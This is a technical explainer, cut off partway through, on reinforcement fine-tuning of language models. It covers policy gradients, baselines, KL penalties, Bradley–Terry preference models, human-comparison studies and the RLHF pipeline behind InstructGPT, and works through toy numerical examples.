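# Fine-tuning language models by reinforcement, from rewards and from pairwise comparisons

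## How a language model learns from a reward

Reinforcement fine-tuning further trains a language model that can already produce fluent text. The model writes outputs for a prompt, a person or a program gives each output a score, and an optimiser changes the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score can come from an answer key, from a test that code passes or fails, or from people's judgements about which of two texts is better. The method for learning from the score is nearly the same in all these cases, and its core dates from 1992.

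Researchers use "reinforcement fine-tuning" broadly to mean any reinforcement learning (RL) on a pretrained language model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses the near-synonym "RL fine-tuning" this way, and the mathematics here applies to this broad sense. Reinforcement Fine-Tuning is also the name of a service OpenAI announced in December 2024, in which a customer supplies prompts and a grader and OpenAI trains one of its reasoning models against them.

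### The policy and the reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. To write, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. Reinforcement learning has its own name for such a model, the policy, written π(y | x): the probability that prompt x leads to the complete output y. That probability is a product, with one factor for each token:

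π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In a toy example with invented numbers, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the policy can produce only three outputs. It starts with "Sydney" or "Canberra", each with probability 0.5. After "Sydney" it always stops. After "Canberra" it either stops, with probability 0.6, or adds "founded in 1788", with probability 0.4. That date is 125 years too early. Output A, "Sydney", has probability 0.5. Output B, "Canberra", has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and output C, "Canberra, founded in 1788", has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

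The reward r(x, y) is a single number for a finished output. Suppose the grader gives A a 0 and B a 1, and gives C half marks, 0.5, for the right city with a wrong date. Nothing arrives while the output is still under way; the grader sees the whole text and returns one number. The policy's mean reward is then

J = 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4

and training tries to raise J. In a real run the mean extends over many thousands of prompts, but one prompt is enough to show the mechanism.

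### What supervised fine-tuning does instead

Before reinforcement, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning. Someone supplies a text that the model ought to produce, and the optimiser raises the probability of that text, token by token. The model generates no text of its own during this training, so the training doesn't measure how good its own attempts are.

In the toy case, each output has a logit, an unnormalised score z, and its probability is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all three outputs. (A real model has no separately adjustable score for each output. All outputs share the same weights, so changing the probability of one also changes others, including outputs to other prompts, which is how training on some prompts carries over to the rest.) The derivative of an output's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability, and with respect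 to another output's logit it is minus that other output's probability. If the supplied text is "Canberra", supervised fine-tuning therefore pushes the logit of B by +0.7, of A by −0.5 and of C by −0.2. Output C is half right but goes down along with A, which is wrong, because the training data contained one good text and no information about the quality of the others.

Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) describes supervised fine-tuning as a per-token update and reinforcement as an update on whole responses. The reinforcement update shows the model what a better response looks like and, more importantly, which responses to avoid. Both methods add gradients of token log-probabilities, but they differ in who wrote the tokens and in whether the weight on a text can be small or negative. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian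 Lens* (2026) similarly relates reinforcement to supervised fine-tuning with reward weights. In practice, supervised fine-tuning needs someone who can write a good answer, while reinforcement needs only someone, or something, that can recognise one.

### The policy gradient

To raise J, the optimiser needs its gradient: the direction in which a small change of the weights θ increases J fastest. Leaving the prompt out of the notation,

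J = Σ π(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Now change θ slightly. The probabilities move. The rewards do not, because the grade of a particular finished text is the same whichever weights produced it. So

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

This is correct but useless as it stands, since nobody can sum over all possible texts. The way out is the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, which is just the chain rule for the logarithm. Substituting it gives

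∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

and the right-hand side is now an average over outputs that the policy itself produces. An average can be estimated from samples: draw some outputs, score them, multiply each score by the gradient of that output's log-probability, and take the mean. Learning of this sort is on-policy, meaning that the outputs come from the current policy and not from a stored dataset. And because the probability of an output is a product over tokens, its log-probability is a sum, so ∇log π(y) is the sum of the gradients for the individual tokens, which ordinary training software computes anyway.

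Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved this result for networks with random units and named the resulting family of algorithms REINFORCE. The name is an acronym for the parts of the update rule, which changes each weight w by

Δw = α (r − b) ∂log π(y)/∂w

with α a step size and b a baseline, for the moment zero. Williams proved that if α is the same for all weights, the average of this update equals α times the true gradient of the expected reward.

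The derivation also explains why the reward need not be differentiable. The reward is just a number that multiplies the gradient of another quantity, and no step of the algorithm takes a derivative of r. Williams remarks in his proof that once the output is fixed, the weights have no further influence on the reward. The grader can therefore be a compiler, a person, or a second neural network whose internals the trainer never accesses. Ordinary backpropagation could not pass through such a grader. It could not even pass through the text, because tokens are discrete and cannot change by the arbitrarily small amounts that a derivative requires.

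For the toy policy, which has one logit per output, the exact gradient on each logit is π(y) × (r(y) − J), the probability of the output times the amount by which its reward exceeds the mean reward.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Gradient on its logit | Probability after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Sydney" | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.42 |
| B: "Canberra" | 0.3 | 1 | +0.18 | 0.37 |
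| C: "Canberra, founded in 1788" | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.02 | 0.21 |

One step raises the mean reward from 0.4 to about 0.47. The probability of output C rises slightly, whereas supervised fine-tuning on "Canberra" lowered it. It rises because C's reward is above the policy's current average, and the update depends only on that comparison. Later in training, when B is common and the average has passed 0.5, C will start to lose probability even though its reward is unchanged.

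### The baseline

A real run estimates the gradient from a handful of samples, so the estimate is noisy. In the toy case with no baseline, drawing A produces no update because its reward is zero. Drawing B moves the three logits by −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2, and drawing C moves them by −0.25, −0.15 and +0.4. The average of these updates, weighted by each output's probability, is exactly the true gradient of −0.2, +0.18 and +0.02, but no single update is much like it. The variance, summed over the three logits, is 0.21.

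Subtracting a baseline b from the reward can reduce the variance of the updates without changing their average. The difference r − b is the output's advantage, and its sign decides whether the output's probability goes up or down. Without a baseline, a draw of A produced no update because its reward is 0. With b = 0.4, the mean reward, its advantage is −0.4, and the update moves the logits by −0.2, +0.12 and +0.08, away from "Sydney". The variance falls to 0.044, about a fifth of what it was.

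It may look suspicious that one can subtract a number from every reward and leave the average update alone. The reason is that probabilities sum to one. The baseline's contribution to the average update is

Σ π(y) b ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇(Σ π(y)) = b ∇1 = 0

(up to a minus sign), and this holds for any b that does not depend on which output the policy drew.

The choice of b matters more when all the rewards are far above zero. Suppose the grader adds 10 to every mark, so that A, B and C earn 10, 11 and 10.5. The exact gradient stays the same, but without a baseline the variance rises from 0.21 to about 69. A draw of "Sydney" now pushes the probability of "Sydney" strongly upwards, because its reward of 10 is positive. The better outputs get larger pushes, which correct this on average, but a short run may have too few draws for that to happen. Williams describes this case for a single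 unit with two possible outputs. If the reward is always positive and the baseline is zero, learning resembles a biased random walk that can settle permanently on the worse output. With a baseline between the two rewards, every step goes towards the better one.

The mean reward is not quite the best baseline. In the toy case, the variance is lowest at b = 0.54, where it is 0.032. Williams already knew that the variance-minimising baseline differs from the mean and is harder to estimate. In the simulations he cites, using it sped up learning only slightly. Practitioners mostly use some form of average.

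For language models, a convenient method is to sample several outputs for the same prompt and use the mean reward of the others as each output's baseline. If four draws give A, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 0.5, then B's baseline is 0.5/3, or about 0.17, and its advantage is about 0.83. Each A has a baseline of 0.5 and an advantage of −0.5. Lambert points out that leaving an output's own reward out of its baseline keeps the estimate exactly unbiased. Using the mean of all four rewards instead shrinks every advantage by the same factor (here 3/4), which is equivalent to taking a smaller step. GRPO, an algorithm commonly used for training on mathematics, starts from this mean of the whole group.

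The proof requires the other outputs' rewards to be independent of the output in question. This holds when the policy draws the outputs separately and the grader marks each one without looking at the rest. If the grader instead ranks the four answers against each other, a good answer lowers the others' rewards and so changes its own baseline, and the proof no longer guarantees an unchanged average.

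### The KL penalty and its optimum

Each step of the update above moves the policy towards giving B probability 1, where the mean reward is highest. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The best policy under this objective puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, or shares it among outputs that tie for the top. Asked for a poem, such a policy would produce the same one every time. Collapse also loses information on factual questions, such as the capital of Australia, because a policy that spreads its probability over several answers shows how uncertain it is. The paper lists reports of such degeneration, with less fluent and less varied text, in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

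The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. Keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π₀, and measure the policy's distance from it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The new objective is the mean reward minus β times the divergence, so a larger β penalizes differences between the distributions more heavily. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that the same objective applies whether the reward r comes from human preferences or from checkable answers.

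The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form, and the derivation is short. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a version in two lines. Define

q(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities in q sum to one. Write the reward as β log exp(r(y)/β), put it under the same logarithm as the penalty, and the objective becomes

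−β KL(π ‖ q) + β log Z

The second term does not depend on π. The first is never positive, and it is zero only when π = q. So q is the unique optimum, and the maximum value is β log Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the result needs only the non-negativity of the divergence, and traces the formula back through control theory in the 2000s. According to Dymetman, language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

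Each output's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.5, the multipliers for the toy rewards 0, 1 and 0.5 are 1, 7.39 and 2.72. They turn the reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into about 0.15, 0.68 and 0.17. The mean reward is now 0.76, and subtracting the divergence penalty of 0.17 gives an objective of 0.59. If the policy always produced "Canberra", the mean reward would be 1 but the penalty would be 0.60, so the objective would be slightly less than the 0.4 it was before training.

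We can also include the penalty in the reward, so the policy gradient method still applies. The adjusted reward for an output y is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). At the first step, the policy π and the reference model π₀ are the same, so the extra term is zero and the update matches the one in the table. B's adjusted reward then falls as its probability increases, while A's rises as its probability decreases. At the optimum, all three outputs have the same adjusted reward, 0.59, so every advantage is zero and learning stops.

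A larger β keeps the optimum closer to the starting policy. At β = 5 the optimal probabilities are 0.46, 0.34 and 0.20, barely different from the start, while at β = 0.1 more than 99% of the probability is on B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that when the reward comes from a trained network, a penalty is also useful because it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which that network learned to score. The book also notes that nobody computes the optimum for a language model by listing responses. Algorithms such as PPO only approximate it. PPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy.

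Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with π₀ as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and q as the posterior that training approximates. They argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning, because maximising reward without the divergence term makes the model's distribution collapse, while other methods that minimise a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. The mathematical equivalence is not in dispute, but their argument against the reinforcement learning frame now looks weaker. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common with the move to reasoning training, and that many such adaptations turn them off entirely. This suggests that the penalty is one safeguard among several rather than essential to the method. It does not refute the collapse argument, which concerns the optimum, because a run with finitely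 many steps may stop well short of it.

For any one prompt, only the differences between rewards matter. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves q unchanged, because the constant cancels against Z. It also leaves the exact gradient unchanged, as the case of the extra 10 marks showed.

### What the update cannot reach

In the toy case, the gradient on each logit has the output's own probability as a factor. An output that the policy never produces gets no score, so it is never reinforced. In the closed form too, an output with a reference probability of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the reward. Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small, which has practically the same effect on training.

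Training can turn a rare behaviour into the normal one. Suppose a correct output has probability 0.001 and reward 1, and every other output has reward 0. The optimum raises the correct output's probability to only about 0.007 at β = 0.5, but to 0.96 at β = 0.1. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses this effect to explain how training under a strong penalty can produce large benchmark gains while only reweighting behaviour already within the model's reach. The optimiser still has to sample the correct output, however, and with 16 samples for the prompt, the chance of drawing it at least once is 1.6%.

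Researchers disagree about how much this limits training in practice. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong when always choosing the most likely token, but right after reinforcement. When the experimenters sampled the model 64 times on each problem before reinforcement, it solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of the samples were correct. This fits the reweighting account well, though 29 easy problems and one small model cannot settle what happens on hard problems. The same paper found further gains from continuing a run for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, and it allows that longer training can add modest real improvements in reasoning.

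Other papers divide along similar lines. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that untrained models catch up with their trained versions when each gets many attempts per problem, and that training narrows the variety of outputs. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) accepts that a correct solution earns no reward if it never appears, but argues that training on solvable sub-tasks can build chains of reasoning that were absent before. This is arithmetically plausible. If a problem needs two steps and the policy manages each one 10% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a hundred tries. If separate training raises each step to 90%, the policy solves the whole problem 81% of the time, even though almost no early sample contained a full solution. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the outcome depends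 on how close the task is to the limit of what the base model can do. On that reading, the two camps are mostly describing tasks at different distances from that limit, and in both cases some attempts must succeed before there is anything to reinforce.

Another limit is that each output gets only one reward, so in the plain form of the algorithm every token in an output receives the same advantage. When the policy draws C, the advantage is 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1. The update makes "Canberra" more likely and also makes "founded in 1788" more likely after it, giving the wrong date as much credit as the right city. Over many draws, stopping after "Canberra" on average becomes more likely relative to continuing, because B, which stops there, has an advantage of +0.6. But the algorithm can separate good words from bad only through differences between outputs, and a difference that is clear in a three-word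 answer can be very faint in one of several thousand tokens. Williams observed that the version of his algorithm with one reward at the end of many steps was especially slow, and attributed this to its spreading credit or blame uniformly over all the earlier steps. His networks were tiny by present standards, so the speeds he observed do not carry over, but the uniform spreading does. PPO reduces the problem by using a second network to estimate a value for each token.

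The exact reward can also be hard to justify. The grader chose to give C half marks. Had it given 0.3, the mean reward would have been 0.36 and C's advantage −0.06, so each draw of C would have lowered its probability instead of raising it. The advantage changes sign when C's reward is 0.375. For a question about capitals, a marking scheme could perhaps fix the value. It is much less clear what would fix it for a poem or a piece of advice, where a grader may be quite sure that one text is better than another but have no idea whether the worse one deserves 0.3 or 0.5.

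## 1927–2017: Comparisons as a measure of quality that has no scale

Psychologists met this problem in marking handwriting. A teacher can usually tell which of two specimens is better, but a mark of 7 out of 10 has no fixed meaning, even for the same marker on different days. In 1927, Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* showed how to build a scale from the choices alone. A judge who sees the same pair several times sometimes changes their verdict, and Thurstone used how often the judge chose each specimen to infer how far apart the two were in perceived quality. If a judge prefers A to B 95% of the time, they must be far apart, and if the figure is 55%, they must be close.

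### From choices to a scale

In Thurstone's account, each look at a specimen produces an impression of its quality, and these impressions vary around a typical value in a bell curve. The judge names whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. In the simplest version, which he called Case V, the impressions vary equally for every specimen. The distance between two specimens, measured in units of this spread, is then √2 × z(p), where p is the proportion of judgements that favour the better one and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but noted that the method allows formal checks of internal consistency. For example, the distance from A to C should equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

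The version that language model researchers use comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalls that his interest arose from sensory tests of things like taste and smell, where "no natural measuring scale is available". The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive worth w and assumes that

P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

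If we write each worth as w = e^s, where s is the item's score, this becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Bradley credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with proposing the same formula for chess in 1929, and notes that in practice it gives nearly the same results as Thurstone's bell curve. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects a number of other derivations, and adds a proof that, under plausible constraints, this is the simplest model of pairwise choice by an explicit measure of simplicity.

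If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C. These odds are ratios of worths, so they multiply, and A should beat C with odds of 4.5 to 1, or about 82% of the time. In scores, A is 1.10 above B and B is 0.41 above C, which puts A about 1.50 above C. Thurstone's Case V also predicts 82%. Real judges' preferences may not match this prediction. They can even form a cycle, with C beating A more often than not, and then no set of scores can reproduce them.

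To fit the scores, a program minimises −log P(winner beats loser), summed over all the comparisons. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down by 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that result, so an expected win changes the scores little and an upset changes them a lot. Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 judgements. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but both were compared with versions 1 and 2, so the fitted worths (0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14) imply that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time. The model predicts about 24 wins for version 1 in its 140 comparisons with version 2, and the tasters gave it 28. Over all the pairs that were compared, the discrepancies were no larger than chance would explain.

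The formula depends only on differences between scores. Scores of 1.5, 0.4 and 0 fit the choices as well as 101.5, 100.4 and 100, so whoever fits the model must choose the zero by convention. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) requires the parameters behind the scores to sum to zero. The missing zero does little harm in reinforcement learning, which also depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt.

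### The case for asking which is better

Suppose a rater's score is the quality of the output plus a personal offset. A strict rater gives a good answer 3 out of 5, a generous rater gives a mediocre answer 4, and the mediocre answer ranks higher. If either rater compares the two answers directly, the offset applies to both and does not affect the choice. A rater's habit of using only the middle of the scale does not affect it either, because a choice depends only on order. Subtracting each rater's average partly corrects the ratings, but only if the raters saw comparable material and each kept to the same standard throughout.

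Judges may not keep to the same scale. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) lists biases that change over time among the calibration problems that comparisons avoid. Thurstone had already described a judge in a generous mood, who sees a little more excellence than usual in both specimens. Drift over weeks therefore matters much less when the judge sees both items at the same moment.

Another argument for comparisons is that nobody has to state how much each quality counts. One answer may be accurate but curt, and another friendly and long with a small error. Whoever writes a marking scheme with separate points for accuracy, tone and brevity has to state how much friendliness makes up for an error, while a judge who only chooses between the answers does not. This argument is weaker than the one about offsets, since a judge can also give a single overall mark without stating any weights.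 But the judge must still decide where on the scale the answer belongs, which was the difficulty with the half-right answer about Canberra.

Unstated weights can also differ from judge to judge. In a small example from Bradley and Terry's original paper, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven. When Bradley pooled the results, the three diets had 8, 12 and 10 wins, and a test found no reliable difference, although a separate test showed that the judges disagreed. Thurstone thought it safe to pool judges only if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features.

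### What a comparison leaves out

A single comparison carries one bit, which records the winner but not how much better it was. Many comparisons together yield distances, but these reflect how reliably judges pick the winner, not how strongly they prefer it. If two letters differ only by a misspelt name, nearly every judge will choose the correct one, and the model will put a large gap between them. If two poems divide the judges evenly, the gap is zero, even if every judge has a strong preference.

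A comparison also doesn't show whether either output is good. If a judge prefers "Sydney" to "Melbourne" as the capital of Australia, the score for "Sydney" will rise although both answers are wrong. Nor does the comparison record the reason for the choice. If the winning answer was both longer and more accurate, the learner has to work out from other comparisons which property mattered.

Comparing items can also take more work than rating them. Fifty items need fifty ratings from each rater, but they form 1,225 pairs. Raters don't have to compare every pair, but the comparisons must connect all the items. If no chain of comparisons links two groups of items, the data cannot place them on a common scale.

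### Studies that collected both

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 participants in each. They randomly assigned each participant either to supply numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that the two groups' errors could be compared. The tasks on taglines and search results had no true answers, so "error" for those tasks means how often participants contradicted one another.

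| Task | Error with comparisons | Error with ratings | Time with comparisons | Time with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
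| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons did better than ratings in every experiment. This is mildly surprising, because two ratings can always be turned into a comparison, so ratings should contain at least as much information. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by scoring each one in their heads. However, the gain was largest for city distances and smallest for taglines, the task in the table most like judging a piece of writing. The experiments therefore support comparisons in general much more strongly than they support the idea that comparisons help most where quality is subjective.

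Fewer errors per answer do not by themselves make comparisons the better format, since one rating carries more information than one choice. Shah and colleagues worked out how accurately each format can recover the underlying scores. For ratings with noise variance σ², spread evenly over d items, the worst-case squared error per item is dσ²/n after n judgements. For comparisons it shrinks at the same rate, d/n, but with a different constant. Collecting more data in both formats therefore doesn't change which is better, as that depends on how noisy each one is. The bounds on the constant for comparisons are too far apart to give a usable noise threshold for choosing between them. The resulting advice is to try both formats on a few items whose true values are known, but this is not much help with poems, which have no known true values.

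*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence more favourable to comparisons of subjective quality. For each of three categories of Chinese painting, five experts judged the same fifty paintings by both comparison and rating, on brushwork, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher with comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the gap tended to be wider for the more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

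The experts made 45,900 comparisons but only 3,750 ratings, and more judgements would make any ranking more stable. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when they used equal numbers of each. Comparisons ordered the paintings well enough, but the researchers still needed ratings to set the scale. They converted the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 by two different methods, and used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points. Without these fixed points, the average difference between the two sets of scores rose from 0.157 to 0.282.

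The best-known study comparing the two formats on text written by language models is *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023). It collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single answers and, independently, choices between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" allowed. Across 500 pairs, the two formats agreed in only 40.6% of cases. Most of the disagreements involved a tie, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner in 45% of cases. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2%. Among the pairs for which both formats produced a winner, about a third were reversals, compared with the half expected by chance.

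Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between a fourth person's choices and the majority of three others, with half credit where only one side called a tie. The conflicting pairs also tended to be close in quality. But the format also seems to change what people attend to. In one example, annotators who compared two answers chose the denser one because the other seemed dull, while annotators who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

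The choice of format then affected the evaluation of the finished system. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human judgements for training. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B. When people compared Alpaca's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Alpaca's win rate was 33.9% without selection, 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers instead, the reward model trained on comparisons no longer had an advantage, as selection added 4.3 points with it and 5 with the one trained on ratings. A developer who collects comparisons, trains on them and then evaluates by comparison may therefore overstate the benefit of collecting them.

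In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), raters marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or just said which of two was better. The rankings from marking errors in isolation and from simple preferences agreed least, and the simple preferences contained the most ties. Marking errors side by side is a middle option that compares the translations and records why one lost, but it takes much more work per pair than a simple choice.

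### Learning to act from human choices

A learner needs far more scores than people can supply, so in the years before 2017 several groups had people judge the behaviour of simple agents and trained a model to predict the judgements. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) surveys this work. In TAMER, a method from 2009, a person watches the agent and marks its actions as good, bad or neutral, and the agent learns to choose actions for which it predicts approval. But a trainer who praises a clumsy first attempt may stop praising it once the agent can do better. COACH, a method from 2017, therefore treats the trainer's feedback as an advantage rather than a reward. Other researchers had people compare whole runs of behaviour, but their agents had only a few moving parts, and the reward was a weighted sum of features that a programmer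 had chosen.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network and tried the method on seven Atari video games and eight simulated robot tasks, which were much harder than the earlier tasks. No language model was involved. The policy was a network that chose the next action from its observations, and the reward model was a second network.

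Their program runs in a loop. The policy acts, and the program takes clips of one to two seconds from its behaviour. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair. The reward model learns to predict these choices, and a standard policy gradient algorithm trains the policy to raise the predicted reward. The updated policy behaves differently, which provides new clips. All the steps run at the same time.

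The reward model assigns a reward to every moment of a clip. It predicts the person's choice with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the sum of these rewards as each clip's score, and training minimises the same loss as before. Because people judge only whole clips, the network has to learn from many of them which moments to reward. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. They normalised the predicted rewards to an average of zero, since comparisons don't determine where zero lies. They also trained several reward models at once and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, though randomly chosen pairs worked better on some tasks.

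The contractors who did most of the judging took three to five seconds per choice, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. On the robot tasks, 700 human choices were enough for a learner that couldn't see the true reward to do nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning that used it. On one task, a four-legged walker, human choices worked better than artificial ones computed from the true reward. The contractors had been instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to help.

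The Atari results, with 5,500 human choices per game, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the policy beat the same sort of algorithm trained on the true score, apparently because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the game gives points only for overtaking it. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. With artificial choices, learning on Pong and BeamRider came close to ordinary reinforcement learning, but on Breakout and Space Invaders it remained worse. Each result with human choices comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

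The best-known result is a backflip. Nobody had a reward function for it, so there was none to hide from the learner or to compare its results against. In less than an hour, Christiano and colleagues themselves made 900 choices between clips of a simulated one-legged robot, and the robot learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat the flip. A backflip is easy to recognise, but it is hard to specify in code and probably impossible to demonstrate by hand with such a body.

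They chose comparisons because they had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. To remove the effect of human inconsistency, they also trained the reward model on either the exact total reward of each clip or only which of two clips had the higher total. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better even though the scores were exact, probably because rewards on these tasks vary widely in size, which makes them hard to predict as numbers. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

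Christiano and colleagues also got poor results when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training and did not update the reward model afterwards. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up the same volley indefinitely. The early clips showed an incompetent player, so the reward model had learned only part of what makes good play, and the policy moved on to behaviour that the comparisons did not cover. Collecting new comparisons during training corrects this, because people see the new behaviour and can reject it.

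A reward model trained alongside a successful policy may not work for training another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze such reward models and used them to train new policies from scratch. On a simulated running robot, with artificially generated choices between clips, the new policies often did badly. The longer the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, the better it performed and the worse the new policies did. McKinney and colleagues suspect that most of the clips in those runs showed good running, so the reward model had little data for judging an untrained policy's falls.

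## 2019–2022: Human choices between texts become a reward

Christiano and colleagues had trained simulated robots and game players, whose behaviour a person can judge from a clip of a second or two. Text takes longer to judge, and a policy must be able to produce language before rewards can improve its writing. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic applied their method to models that had already learned to write by predicting text from the internet. This approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

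### The three stages

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method in three stages. They used it to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

First, people write good outputs for about 13,000 prompts, and supervised fine-tuning makes those outputs more likely. This helps reinforcement, which can only strengthen outputs that the policy sometimes produces. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the reference model.

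In the second stage, models write several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and people judge which are better. The reward model learns to predict these judgements. It starts as a copy of the supervised model, but the developer replaces the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number. If people chose output y_w over output y_l for prompt x, training minimises

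loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen output at 1.2 and the rejected one at 0.2. It then gives the person's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other output, the loss would be 1.31.

This is the Bradley–Terry loss. In Bradley's taste test, each product had its own score, and the fit gave no information about a product that nobody had tasted. A reward model instead computes the score from the text, so it can score outputs that nobody has compared. Reinforcement learning depends on this because the policy keeps generating new outputs.

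In the third stage, the policy writes outputs for about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and the PPO algorithm changes the policy to raise the score minus a KL penalty. This stage needs no human labels. Because the reward model's loss doesn't determine which score counts as zero, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written outputs averaged zero. After the third stage, the developer can collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs and repeat the last two stages.

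### How PPO changes the policy

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method for taking several optimisation steps on each batch of outputs. Reusing a batch is useful because generating outputs is slow. The plain policy gradient is correct only for the first step, since it requires outputs drawn from the current policy and each step changes the policy.

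At the start of each round, the policy generates a batch of outputs and the program records the probability of every token. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used batches of 512 for its smaller model and made four passes over each batch.

The program then assigns rewards to tokens. Every token receives

−β log( π(token) / π₀(token) )

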